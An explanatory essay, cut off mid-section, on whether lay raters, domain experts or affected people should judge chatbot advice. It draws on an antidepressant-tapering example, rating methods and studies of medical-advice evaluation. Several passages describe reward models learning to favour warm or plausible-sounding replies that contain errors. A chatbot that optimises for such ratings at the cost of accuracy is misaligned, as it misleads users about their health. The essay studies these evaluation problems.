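# Who should judge AI advice: the public, domain experts or the people affected

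## How AI advice is judged, and by whom

AI chatbots now answer questions about medicines, contracts, scripture and marriages. The companies that build them and the researchers who test them need to tell good answers from bad ones. For much of this advice there is no answer key, so they ask people, known as raters, to read the answers and mark them.

The people who rate AI advice fall into three overlapping groups. The lay public have no professional training in the subject of the advice, and researchers usually reach them through a sample. Domain experts, such as physicians, lawyers, religious scholars and ethicists, have recognised training or standing in the subject. An affected community is made up of the people whose lives the advice bears on directly, such as patients, members of a faith, the person who asked and sometimes that person's family.

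Many US adults turn to chatbots for advice on health and personal matters. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Some 22% look for information about treatments, and 15% want help deciding whether to see a doctor. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a smaller share, 10% of US adults, reported turning to chatbots for emotional support or advice.

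### One answer and three markers

Suppose a woman who has taken an antidepressant for a year asks a chatbot whether she should stop. She feels well, but she has gained weight and blames the drug. The chatbot congratulates her on her recovery, then advises her to come off the drug in steps over several weeks, with a doctor's help. It says withdrawal symptoms may appear in the first few days and will be gone within ten days. It ends by saying that most people are eventually glad to be free of medication.

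A member of the public reads this and finds it clear, kind and sensible. She gives it a high mark.

A psychiatrist approves of the steps but marks the reply down because the chatbot never asked how many episodes of depression the woman had been through. How long she should stay on treatment before stopping depends on that history. NHS Scotland's *Considerations for reduction and/or stopping an antidepressant* gives six months for a first episode and 12 or 24 months for people with more episodes and relapses.

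A former patient gives the advice the lowest mark because he objects to the words "gone within ten". He had dizziness and electric-shock sensations for months after his last tablet, and he thinks a reader who believes the promise will mistake longer-lasting symptoms for a relapse or something worse. He is drawing on lived experience, which is knowledge gained by going through something oneself. A former patient who had an easy withdrawal might not have noticed the problem, and a psychiatrist who had once taken the drug might have caught it.

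In research on AI mental health advice, professionals have mostly been the judges. The 2026 review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* covers four studies of chatbots' answers to patients' and carers' questions, all of which used professionals' answers or ratings as the standard. In one, psychiatrists rated answers to common antidepressant questions without knowing whether a chatbot or another psychiatrist had written them.

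### Facts, aims and manner

The three markers disagree less than their marks suggest, because each focused on a different part of the reply. The first part is its facts, or claims about the world, here that it is better to stop the medication in steps and that symptoms pass within ten days. The second is its aims, the assumed goals behind the advice, here that success means being free of medication. The third is its manner, the tone and wording used with the woman.

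Evidence can settle the facts, at least in principle. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets standards of care. Under its *Quality statement 4* (2023), adults who stop antidepressants should reduce the dose in stages while a professional monitors them for withdrawal symptoms and returning depression. A meta-analysis in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, which pooled 76 randomised trials with over 17,000 adults, supports a gradual approach. According to Scimex's *Slowly coming off antidepressants with support could reduce depression relapse*, slow tapering (over more than four weeks) with psychological support worked better than fast or abrupt stopping and could prevent about one relapse for every five people.

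The length of withdrawal is harder to judge. Psychiatric News' *Slow tapering of medication and psychological support limits depression relapse* notes that those trials had little data on withdrawal symptoms. According to NHS Scotland, symptoms generally subside within seven to ten days, but some people have severe or prolonged ones. The chatbot's unqualified promise is therefore wrong, but it is close enough to the usual course that a busy expert could accept it.

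A psychiatrist has the training to check most of this. Many lay readers doubt that they could. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 44% were not confident they could tell true from false in health information from chatbots. Confidence is a poor measure of skill, though, and some of the other 56% may be overconfident. Former patients may have known something that the experts' reference texts lacked. BJGP Life's *Antidepressant withdrawal syndrome and its management*, written for British general practitioners, reports complaints from patients that withdrawal was more common, more severe and longer than official guidelines had indicated. But a patient who has been through severe withdrawal can't tell from that experience how common it is.

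No trial can establish what the woman should aim for. Under NICE guidance, the patient and the professional agree on whether to stop and how quickly, and they wait to cut the dose again until withdrawal symptoms have gone or are "tolerable". Only the woman can report whether she can tolerate them. The psychiatrist can estimate the risk of relapse far better than she can, but reasonable people differ on whether that also gives him a say in how much weight gain the lower risk is worth. The former patient has faced the same choice, but he may assume too quickly that her job, family and fear of relapse are similar to his.

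The woman herself is the best judge of the reply's tone, because she knows whether the congratulations pleased her or grated. A lay rater is in a fairly similar position, since neither has training, but the rater has nothing at risk. The psychiatrist reads the reply as a colleague would and may be slow to notice a phrase that frightens a patient. But he may also have seen what happens after breezy reassurance when the symptoms don't go away.

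The parts of a reply are not always easy to separate. "Gone within ten days" is both a factual claim and the most comforting line in the reply. A rater who gives the whole reply one mark can easily reward the error along with the comfort.

### Collecting the verdicts, and using them

Much therefore depends on what raters have to do. In the simplest arrangement, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, a choice known as a pairwise preference. This is quick, and people can do it without being able to explain what makes an answer good. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that human feedback is appealing because developers find it very hard to write down a formula for success at a complex task, yet people can often recognise success when they see it.

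However, raters don't record why they chose a reply. Suppose the chatbot produces a second reply to the woman that is curt but accurate about withdrawal. If one rater picks the first reply for its warmth and another picks it for its clear instructions, their records will be identical. Even if both replies were dangerous, one would still be recorded as the better reply.

The alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria against which raters mark each answer. Jafari and colleagues gave three psychiatrists a rubric with eight factors, each marked on a five-point scale. Two covered the severity and likelihood of harm, and six covered quality, including correctness and empathy as separate factors. In HealthBench, a large dataset for testing medical AI, physicians simply mark each criterion as met or not met. A rubric for the antidepressant question might include "advises reducing the dose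 in stages", "mentions that withdrawal can be prolonged" and "asks what the person hopes to gain by stopping". Raters would then mark facts and aims separately, and could do the same for manner. But they can only mark what is on the list. If nobody thought to include prolonged withdrawal, the former patient can't record his objection.

Developers and researchers use the verdicts to train models, to compare them, and to decide whether to release them. In training, pairwise preferences usually go into a reward model. This is a second model that learns from the raters' choices to give any answer a score, and the scores stand in for human judgement from then on. In the most common design, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater would prefer one answer to the other:

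P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and when the gap is one point, the chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer is about 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. If the raters tended to prefer warm replies with small errors, the reward model would learn that preference, and it would affect the chatbot's replies in conversations that no rater saw. A few people can have a large effect in this way. Jafari and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 carefully selected examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task.

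A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme, which lets researchers compare models by their scores. A bias in the marking puts the wrong model at the top of the table. Developers also use ratings to decide whether a system is fit for public release. Training a reward model only requires knowing which of two answers is better, but before a release the developer needs to know how bad the worst answers are. An average can conceal that. For example, 99 sensible replies about tapering a medication will hide one that tells a patient to stop taking her tablets immediately.

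### Agreement and accuracy

For any of these uses, the marks need to be reliable and valid. They are reliable when different raters give the same answer the same mark, and valid when they track what matters, such as whether the medical claims are true or whether the woman would feel understood.

Reliability is the easier of the two to measure. Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters gave the same mark. It overstates a panel's reliability when one verdict is very common. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (both pass in 81% of cases, both fail in 1%).

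Kappa corrects for this. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa measures how far agreement between raters exceeds chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models sort rubric criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. The models' agreement was 80%, compared with 65% expected by chance. Kappa is then 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43, so the models achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. For comparison with human experts, they cite field trials in which the diagnosis of major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28, despite structured criteria.

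For marks on a scale, where a 4 is nearer to a 5 than a 1 is, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers; the rest comes from the raters and from error. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the psychiatrists' overall ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation reflected the answers themselves. By the convention they follow, anything below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. The ICC rose to 0.525 for the mean of the three psychiatrists' marks. If the answers in a sample are all about equally good, the ICC comes out low even when the raters are careful.

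None of these numbers shows that the raters are right. Three members of the public could all give the antidepressant reply full marks for accuracy, even though its ten-day promise is wrong about withdrawal. Experts can also agree on a wrong rating if they all learned from the same faulty guideline.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide a small real example in *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*. They put 48 mental health questions to eight chatbots, and two psychiatrists marked every answer for information quality, openness about sources and empathy. Before discussing their differences, the psychiatrists agreed on 79.82% of marks, with a mean ICC of 0.808, which is excellent by the convention above. Two volunteers without medical training then marked empathy on the same five-point scale, from the viewpoint of someone looking for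 help. The psychiatrists' panel gave an empathy score of 4 or 5 to 54.2% of the answers from Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, compared with 27.1% for the volunteers' panel.

If the empathy mark is meant to predict how a user would feel, the psychiatrists' consistency doesn't guarantee that they measured this. The volunteers may not have measured it either, since there were only two of them, with a third to settle disputes, and they were imagining distress they may never have felt. The ICC of 0.808 is also an average over all the scales the psychiatrists marked by hand, so their agreement on empathy alone could have been lower.

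## What a representative sample of the public can show

To find out what the public thinks of AI advice, researchers need a representative sample, a group chosen or weighted so that its make-up matches that of a stated population, such as the adults of one country. Two volunteers cannot represent the public, however carefully they mark the advice.

### The case for asking

One reason to ask the public is that a chatbot's default behaviour affects millions of people who had no part in setting it. A psychiatrist, by contrast, advises his own patients, who can go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes a survey the company used to review the rules for its models, starts from the view that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

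Another reason is that no profession has special authority over what advice should aim for. The psychiatrist's training didn't settle what the woman with the antidepressant should aim for, and no qualification settles whether advice about a troubled marriage should lean towards saving it. If a chatbot has to lean one way by default, the views of its users seem a better guide than those of whoever wrote its instructions.

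Developers already use human raters to judge AI answers. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, point out that these raters are often a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to recruit, and that such pools over-represent some groups. The reward model then learns the skew. Some researchers have tested this claim. The argument that people who live with the result should have a say is a moral one, and it would hold even if the public judged no better than a developer's own staff.

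### Himmelreich's objections

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), raises five objections to having more people take part in more decisions about AI. His first is that AI doesn't call for democratic legitimacy. Citizens can demand a say over a state because it coerces them, affects most of their lives and organises their cooperation, but an AI system on its own does none of these things. When AI becomes part of something that does, such as a tax system, legislatures and regulators already exist to control it, so he considers wider participation redundant. He also objects that participation uses up resources in a way that leads to injustice, that it is "morally myopic", and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices its supporters care about. He would rather make the administrative and executive bodies that govern AI more democratic, and leave the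 details of development to experts and firms.

Himmelreich has something more ambitious than a survey in mind, and some of his objections are weaker against a survey. His division of labour also fits advice badly. A parliament may require medical chatbots to be safe, but whoever writes the training instructions decides whether a chatbot should treat life without medication as the goal, which is also a question of value. Still, the woman can ignore a chatbot in a way that she can't ignore the tax office, which weakens the claim that anyone owes her a say. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer the sceptics more generally, describing eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions, though they accept that democratising it may have drawbacks.

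The charge of moral myopia is harder to answer because it also applies to surveys. A survey records what people think, and they may be wrong. If 70% of a country's adults wrongly believed that antidepressant withdrawal always ends within ten days, a representative sample would show about 70% believing it, and a larger sample would only make that estimate more precise. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), who collected ratings from 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, acknowledge that short-sighted or poorly informed preferences can conflict with the raters' own interests. Their example is people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence of harm.

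On questions about what AI advice should aim for, public opinion is closer to what a developer needs to know, but a quick answer may not record that opinion well. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a reanalysis of the PRISM data, warns that people mention whatever is on their minds at the time. Someone who doesn't ask for accuracy may take it for granted.

### From a population to a verdict

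Researchers first have to define the population. They often choose the adults of one country, because they can match the sample to census data. They could instead choose a chatbot's users, but that would leave out a husband whose wife asks it whether to divorce him. Choosing everyone the advice affects would include him, but nobody has a list of those people. A survey can't settle which population is right, because the researchers would first have to decide whom to survey.

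The cheapest way to recruit people is to let users volunteer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of how people judge chatbots, recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and 79.5% of its respondents used AI chat every day. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, also relies on volunteers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) criticises it for this and for verdicts that often follow only a brief exchange.

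Crowdworkers sign up with a platform such as Prolific to do online tasks for pay. Researchers know something about these workers and can remove those who don't make an effort. But crowdworkers have to be comfortable online, and many studies require them to read English.

In a quota sample, researchers decide in advance how many people of each age, gender or ethnic group to include. The sample then resembles the population on those features, though perhaps not on others. A 70-year-old who does paid tasks online is probably not typical of 70-year-olds in her attitude to chatbots. A national probability sample reduces this problem by drawing people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses. But many of those selected will refuse to take part, and the method is slow and expensive. PRISM, OpenAI's survey and the study by Petrova and colleagues did not use national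 probability samples.

Researchers then use weights to correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the sample. A person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose people aged 55 and over are 35% of a country's adults but only 15% of 1,125 raters. Each older rater then counts as 0.35 / 0.15 = 2.33 people, and each younger rater as 0.65 / 0.85 = 0.76. If 58% of the younger raters and 30% of the older ones prefer a warm answer to a blunt one, weighting reduces support for the warm answer from 53.8% to 48.2%, so it loses its majority.

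The weighted result depends heavily on about 169 older raters, and it is only as precise as a result from an unweighted sample of about 856 people. Weights also correct only for the features that researchers include. Sana and colleagues drew a panel of 145 people from PRISM's raters, the largest panel that could closely match US adults on seven features, including religion, education and marital status. Small language models trained on the panel's preferences came closer than models trained on the whole pool to a set of 75 principles that other researchers had drawn up from a representative US panel. Keeping all the raters and weighting them also helped, but less. However, Sana and colleagues didn't require panel members to live in the United States, and some took part from elsewhere, so some were probably not American.

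The last step is aggregation, which turns many verdicts into one. Averaging the ratings gives people with strong feelings more influence than lukewarm ones, while counting first choices gives everyone the same influence. The choice of rule can change the winner, so Sana and colleagues combined their rankings in six ways, and the panel's models came first in all of them.

### Small groups and margins of error

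Even a perfectly random sample differs from its population by luck. The margin of error is a measure of how large that difference is likely to be. For a share p among n people, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) surveyed 1,125 raters. For a 50% result, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,125) = 0.029, or about 3 points, so the true figure probably lies between 47% and 53%. The weighted 48.2% for the warm answer is therefore too close to 50% to show whether the true figure is above or below half, especially since weighting widens the margin to about 3.3 points.

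If 5% of the population have been through prolonged withdrawal from an antidepressant, a sample of 1,125 will include about 56 of them. The margin of error for that group is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 56) = 0.131, or about 13 points. If half of the 56 reject the chatbot's reply about stopping, the true share among all such patients could be anywhere from 37% to 63%. To reduce that margin to 3 points, researchers would need nearly 1,070 former patients, which means an ordinary sample of more than 21,000 people. It is much cheaper to recruit extra former patients deliberately and give their answers less weight when calculating the figure for the whole population.

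Margins of error are even wider when raters don't all see the same items. In the survey of 1,125 people, each person rated 10 of the 343 questions, so each question received only 32 or 33 ratings. The margin of error for a percentage on any one question is about 17 points, and a group that made up 5% of the sample would have supplied one or two of those ratings.

A larger sample reduces this noise but still dilutes the small group's view. Suppose all 56 former patients reject the reply and 80% of the other raters approve of it. Overall approval is then 76%, only 4 points lower than if the former patients had approved at the same rate as everyone else, so the reply still looks popular to the developer. A representative sample is supposed to give 5% of the people 5% of the weight, so this isn't a sampling error. The researchers could look at the former patients separately, but only if they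 had asked who had been through prolonged withdrawal, which questions about age, gender and ethnicity wouldn't reveal.

### Where groups differ

Kirk and colleagues ran PRISM in late 2023, using models that developers have since replaced. The 1,500 participants were English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, and included samples matched to the UK and US censuses on age, ethnicity and gender. Coverage elsewhere was thin. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* counts one African country and two South American ones. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers asked them to hold some conversations about their values and some about issues that people around them disagree about. Participants rated replies from up to four models at a time on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The study covered 21 models in 8,011 conversations.

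The rankings depended a good deal on who did the rating. With samples of 100 people, chance alone could change the order of the top ten models. One model fell four places among US participants, another fell seven in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. Some of these differences could reflect what people in each place chose to talk about, although the researchers balanced the types of conversation. They also found that people who had asked much the same thing, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

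To test the effect of a skewed pool, Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody, then used the other participants' ratings to estimate how well that model would suit them. Small panels were more likely to pick a poor model, and panels of 100 American men served the US sample worse than mixed panels did. The models chosen by panels of 100 white Americans seemed to suit the population slightly better on average than those chosen by representative panels, but they left non-white people worse off. The simulation supports the worry about unrepresentative raters, and a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed the worse results for non-white people.

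No model satisfied most people. Even the most popular one in the US sample was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US for a larger project called HUMAINE. They divided participants into 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics within each country, and weighted the results to census data. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at least three times, then chose the better model or declared a tie on each of five measures. Health was the most common topic, at 12.9% of conversations.

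These raters' preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, made by the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the same age groups in the UK, it came second and tenth. The researchers didn't recruit by gender, education or income, so they can't say whether any of those matters more than age. All three work for Prolific, which supplies raters to researchers and has an interest in showing that recruitment matters, but they have published the data for others to check.

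The study also shows that a survey can be cheap. Participants earned £9 an hour and the median session took about 15 minutes, so one comparison cost roughly £2.25 in pay. Himmelreich's complaint about resources is weak at that price.

HUMAINE gives more support to the objection that a sample records opinion. Participants declared a tie on "trust, ethics and safety" in 65% of comparisons but on the overall winner in only 10%, so in at least 55% they picked a winner while seeing no difference in safety. Petrova and colleagues can't tell whether the models were equally safe or whether ordinary conversations rarely bring out the differences. They suggest building scenarios to test for such differences, including requests for high-stakes advice. Until someone does, a model's popularity in open conversation is weak evidence that its medical advice is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with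 the public in this study but ranked 13th on HELM, a collection of technical tests.

### What a developer does with the answers

PRISM and HUMAINE produced public datasets, and neither team reports that a developer changed a model as a result. OpenAI, by contrast, could revise its own Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. In 2025 the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, and a third of the participants were in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. For every prompt they ranked four answers, explained their choices, scored a set of criteria and wrote some criteria of their own.

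OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having one of its models apply the document to rank the same answers. Participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The model that applied the Spec had already learned from human preferences, so it may have agreed with the participants whatever the Spec said, which would inflate the 80% figure. The participants ranked sample answers and never reviewed the Spec. OpenAI concentrated on the preferences they shared and left their disagreements to later research, so its account gives little idea of where countries or age groups differed.

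OpenAI staff drafted proposals where participants' judgments differed from the Model Spec. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. A secondary account, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), lists guidelines for political content among the updates. OpenAI's reviewers weighed risks that participants had no reason to consider when judging one answer at a time, such as whether a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a mass scale. This is a sensible response to the objection that participants are short-sighted, but it also means that the public only advised the company, which made the decisions without checking the final proposals with the participants.

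The written explanations provided information that rankings alone would not have. After reading the explanations for one conversation, a researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which OpenAI's automated analysis had missed.

OpenAI is still investing in collective alignment as a form of public feedback, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*. In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that participants had scored and written, an average of about 15 for each prompt. They also made a short list for each prompt, with up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a request to explain the Islamic context, but the short one leaves it out. The researchers acknowledge that the short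 lists often reflect the dominant views in their participant pool.

They then tested whether the criteria could predict what people would prefer. They had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, an individual rater preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Combining the rankings averages out much of the disagreement between raters, so a developer who looked only at the 75% would overestimate how often any one user would agree with the scores.

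## Medical advice: what lay readers miss and what clinicians miss

OpenAI's participants ranked answers on subjects where people can reasonably want different things. In medicine, evidence can settle many questions, so researchers can test whether the answers people like are also correct.

### Lay readers and inaccurate answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 300 people judge medical answers written by doctors and by a language model. The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025, and MIT Media Lab summarises it in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

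The researchers took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, a telemedicine site, along with the doctors' replies. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians marked each of the model's answers "yes", "maybe" or "no" for accuracy. An answer counted as highly accurate if no physician marked it "no" and at most two marked it "maybe". 56% of the answers met that standard, and the other 44% were classed as low accuracy. The researchers picked 30 answers from each group, plus 30 of the doctors' replies.

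The study recruited 300 people online and divided them among three experiments. Each person read ten questions with one answer apiece. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They marked each answer as valid or not and used a five-point scale for everything else.

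| Lay readers' rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The readers rated the accurate AI answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones, but the difference is too small to be of much use. If a developer showed each of the 150 AI answers to one such reader and dropped those the reader called invalid, the share of low-accuracy answers would fall from 44% to about 42%.

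In one of the HealthTap questions, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Its answer sounds modest and is easy to read, and only someone who knows the condition would notice that it suggests the wrong treatment.

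The study's data don't fully support some of its conclusions. MIT Media Lab writes that people were inclined to follow "potentially harmful" advice, but an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as low-accuracy, so some of the 30 low-accuracy answers were probably vague or incomplete rather than dangerous. Readers' willingness to follow the advice or to seek medical attention afterwards also didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

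The comparison is also a little unfair to the doctors, who seem to have typed their replies in a hurry. One reply begins "2 difficulties with: this question". Readers rated the doctors' answers 3.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.58 and 4.48 for the two groups of AI answers. Shekar and colleagues found no significant differences in length, sentiment or a standard readability score, but that score is based on the length of words and sentences, so it doesn't detect garbled phrasing. Readers may have called the AI's answers valid partly because they were tidier.

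The participants only imagined being the patient, and most were between 18 and 49. GPT-3 is also long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make readers better at finding those that remain, which may be harder to spot in more fluent prose.

### Bias among the physicians

In the third experiment, the researchers told 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, and chose the label at random. The label had little effect on most ratings, but people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them.

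The physicians reacted to the source too. Three of the four who had marked the model's answers went on to mark the HealthTap doctors' replies, knowing which were which. Six other physicians from the same institutions marked both sets without knowing the source. The six rated the two sets about equally for accuracy, strength and completeness, but the three who knew the source gave the AI's answers significantly lower marks on all three.

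MIT Media Lab says the experts found the AI's answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors', but the detailed results don't support this. The physicians who didn't know the source of the answers saw no significant difference, and those who did know favoured the doctors. The two panels had different members, so the three physicians who knew the source may also have been harder on the AI's answers for other reasons.

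This makes the main finding less certain. The three physicians who rated the AI lower also helped sort its answers into high- and low-accuracy groups. If they were too strict, some answers in the low-accuracy group were more accurate than their label indicated, and lay readers who accepted them were not mistaken. Hiding the source from the physicians from the start would have easily avoided the problem.

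### When physicians relabel users' choices

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared physicians with users on a much larger scale. They gathered about 104,000 questions from public datasets, each with at least two chatbot answers and a label, usually from an ordinary user, marking the preferred one. A language model picked out the 7,034 medical cases, and three physicians independently chose the better answer in each.

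The three were unanimous in 55.2% of cases and split two to one in the rest. In a unanimous case, any two of the physicians agree. In a split case, only one of the three possible pairs of physicians does. The average agreement between two physicians is therefore

0.552 + 0.448 / 3 = 0.70

Physicians matched the original user labels 60 to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between two answers. They agreed with each other only 6 to 10 percentage points more often than they agreed with users.

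A simple model gives a sense of what the gap means. Suppose every case has one clinically better answer, and each physician independently picks it with probability q. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.70

This gives a q of about 0.82, so a single physician would be wrong almost one time in five. To match such physicians 60 to 64% of the time, users would have to pick the better answer in 66 to 72% of cases, which is clearly worse than a physician but clearly better than chance. The model is crude, because some pairs are harder than others and some have no better answer.

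Lyu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47 for the three physicians, which doesn't quite fit with 70% agreement. If raters have similar habits and only two options, chance agreement is at least 50%, so kappa could be at most 0.40. The physicians may have been able to record ties, which would lower the agreement expected by chance.

Lyu and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences, but such differences don't imply that the users got their facts wrong. The physicians also revised a rubric for each pair of answers, and many of their changes went beyond factual corrections to safety and how the chatbot should communicate. One principle the team drew from these rubrics is that the chatbot should use calm language to explain how serious a problem might be. If a physician preferred one answer for its calm language and a user preferred the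 other for its brevity, that would count as a mismatch even if both answers were correct.

Many of the users had also asked the question themselves, because a large part of the data came from Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a question and then vote on the replies. They knew what they wanted to find out and how much they already knew, while the physicians had to guess. But these visitors are volunteers, not a representative sample of the public. Some probably worked in health care, since the questions included exam problems and drafts of clinical notes. A developer therefore can't use the 60 to 64% figure to estimate how often physicians would agree with a representative sample.

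The physicians probably judged each case quickly. Their recorded work came to 632 hours, or about 5.4 minutes per case, split between at least two physicians. Seven of the nine authors are affiliated with Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and the paper promotes a training method that relies on physicians' corrections. A wide gap between users and physicians helps justify that method. The team has promised to release the data once the paper is accepted, which would let others check the gap.

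### What lay readers go by

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, had three chatbots answer the same 30 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers on separate scales, without knowing which chatbot had written them.

The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, giving ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for Claude 4.1 Opus and 3.49 for Gemini Pro 2.5. The laypeople noticed differences in how far the answers gave them clear steps to take, and on this they ranked the chatbots in the same order as the physicians had for completeness. But the laypeople's trust hardly varied, averaging 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.91 for Claude.

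Ten readers with an average age of about 25 are weak evidence about laypeople in general. The researchers also capped the length of Claude's answers, which could have lowered its marks for completeness. Still, the pattern matches the larger study by Shekar and colleagues, in which laypeople's trust rose only slightly with accuracy.

Readers who can't check a medical claim may judge it by whether it sounds right. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg tested this in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* in July 2025 with 1,502 US adults, recruited to approximate the country's demographics. Participants read advice to fictional patients and rated its credibility from 1 to 5. One patient wanted to lower their cholesterol and another had chest discomfort. Half of the participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as cutting down on saturated fat or going straight to the emergency room.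 The other half read advice that the researchers considered accurate but counterintuitive. For cholesterol, the advice was to eat full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates. For chest discomfort, it was to treat acid reflux, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely.

The counterintuitive advice scored 3.12 for credibility, compared with 3.46 for the intuitive advice. The gap was 0.20 points for the cholesterol question and 0.48 for the chest discomfort question, so people relied more on their expectations when the danger was greater.

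This would be a problem for anyone who trains a chatbot on lay ratings. The reward model would learn to favor advice that sounds right over advice that is true but surprising, most often on the dangerous questions. The woman who wants to stop her antidepressant, for example, might need to hear that feeling worse after the last tablet doesn't always mean her depression has returned. Some readers would find that less believable than advice to go back on the drug.

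However, the participants may have been reasonable to doubt the advice about reflux. If the chatbot is wrong about a heart attack, the patient may die, whereas an unnecessary trip to the emergency room wastes an evening and some money. A reader who can't check the reasoning has good reason to prefer the cautious answer. The dairy advice is also debatable, so low marks for it aren't clear evidence of a mistake.

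The supposed source of the advice affected its credibility about as much as the content did. Landrum and colleagues told participants that the advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Its credibility score was 3.53 with the human nurse as the source, and 3.13 and 3.21 with the two AI sources. People who were more sceptical of medicine tended to think the AI nurse more competent, though the correlation was only 0.18. A developer can remove this kind of bias by hiding the source, but people will still notice when a claim is surprising.

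### What clinicians can't see in the text

A physician who grades a chatbot's answer usually sees the question and the reply. Whether the advice works also depends on what the patient typed, what they left out and what they did after reading the reply.

For the randomised trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed in the brain. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to decide what might be wrong and what to do, as though it were happening at home. Some had to use a chatbot built on a model from OpenAI, Meta or Cohere, while the control group could use any source they liked.

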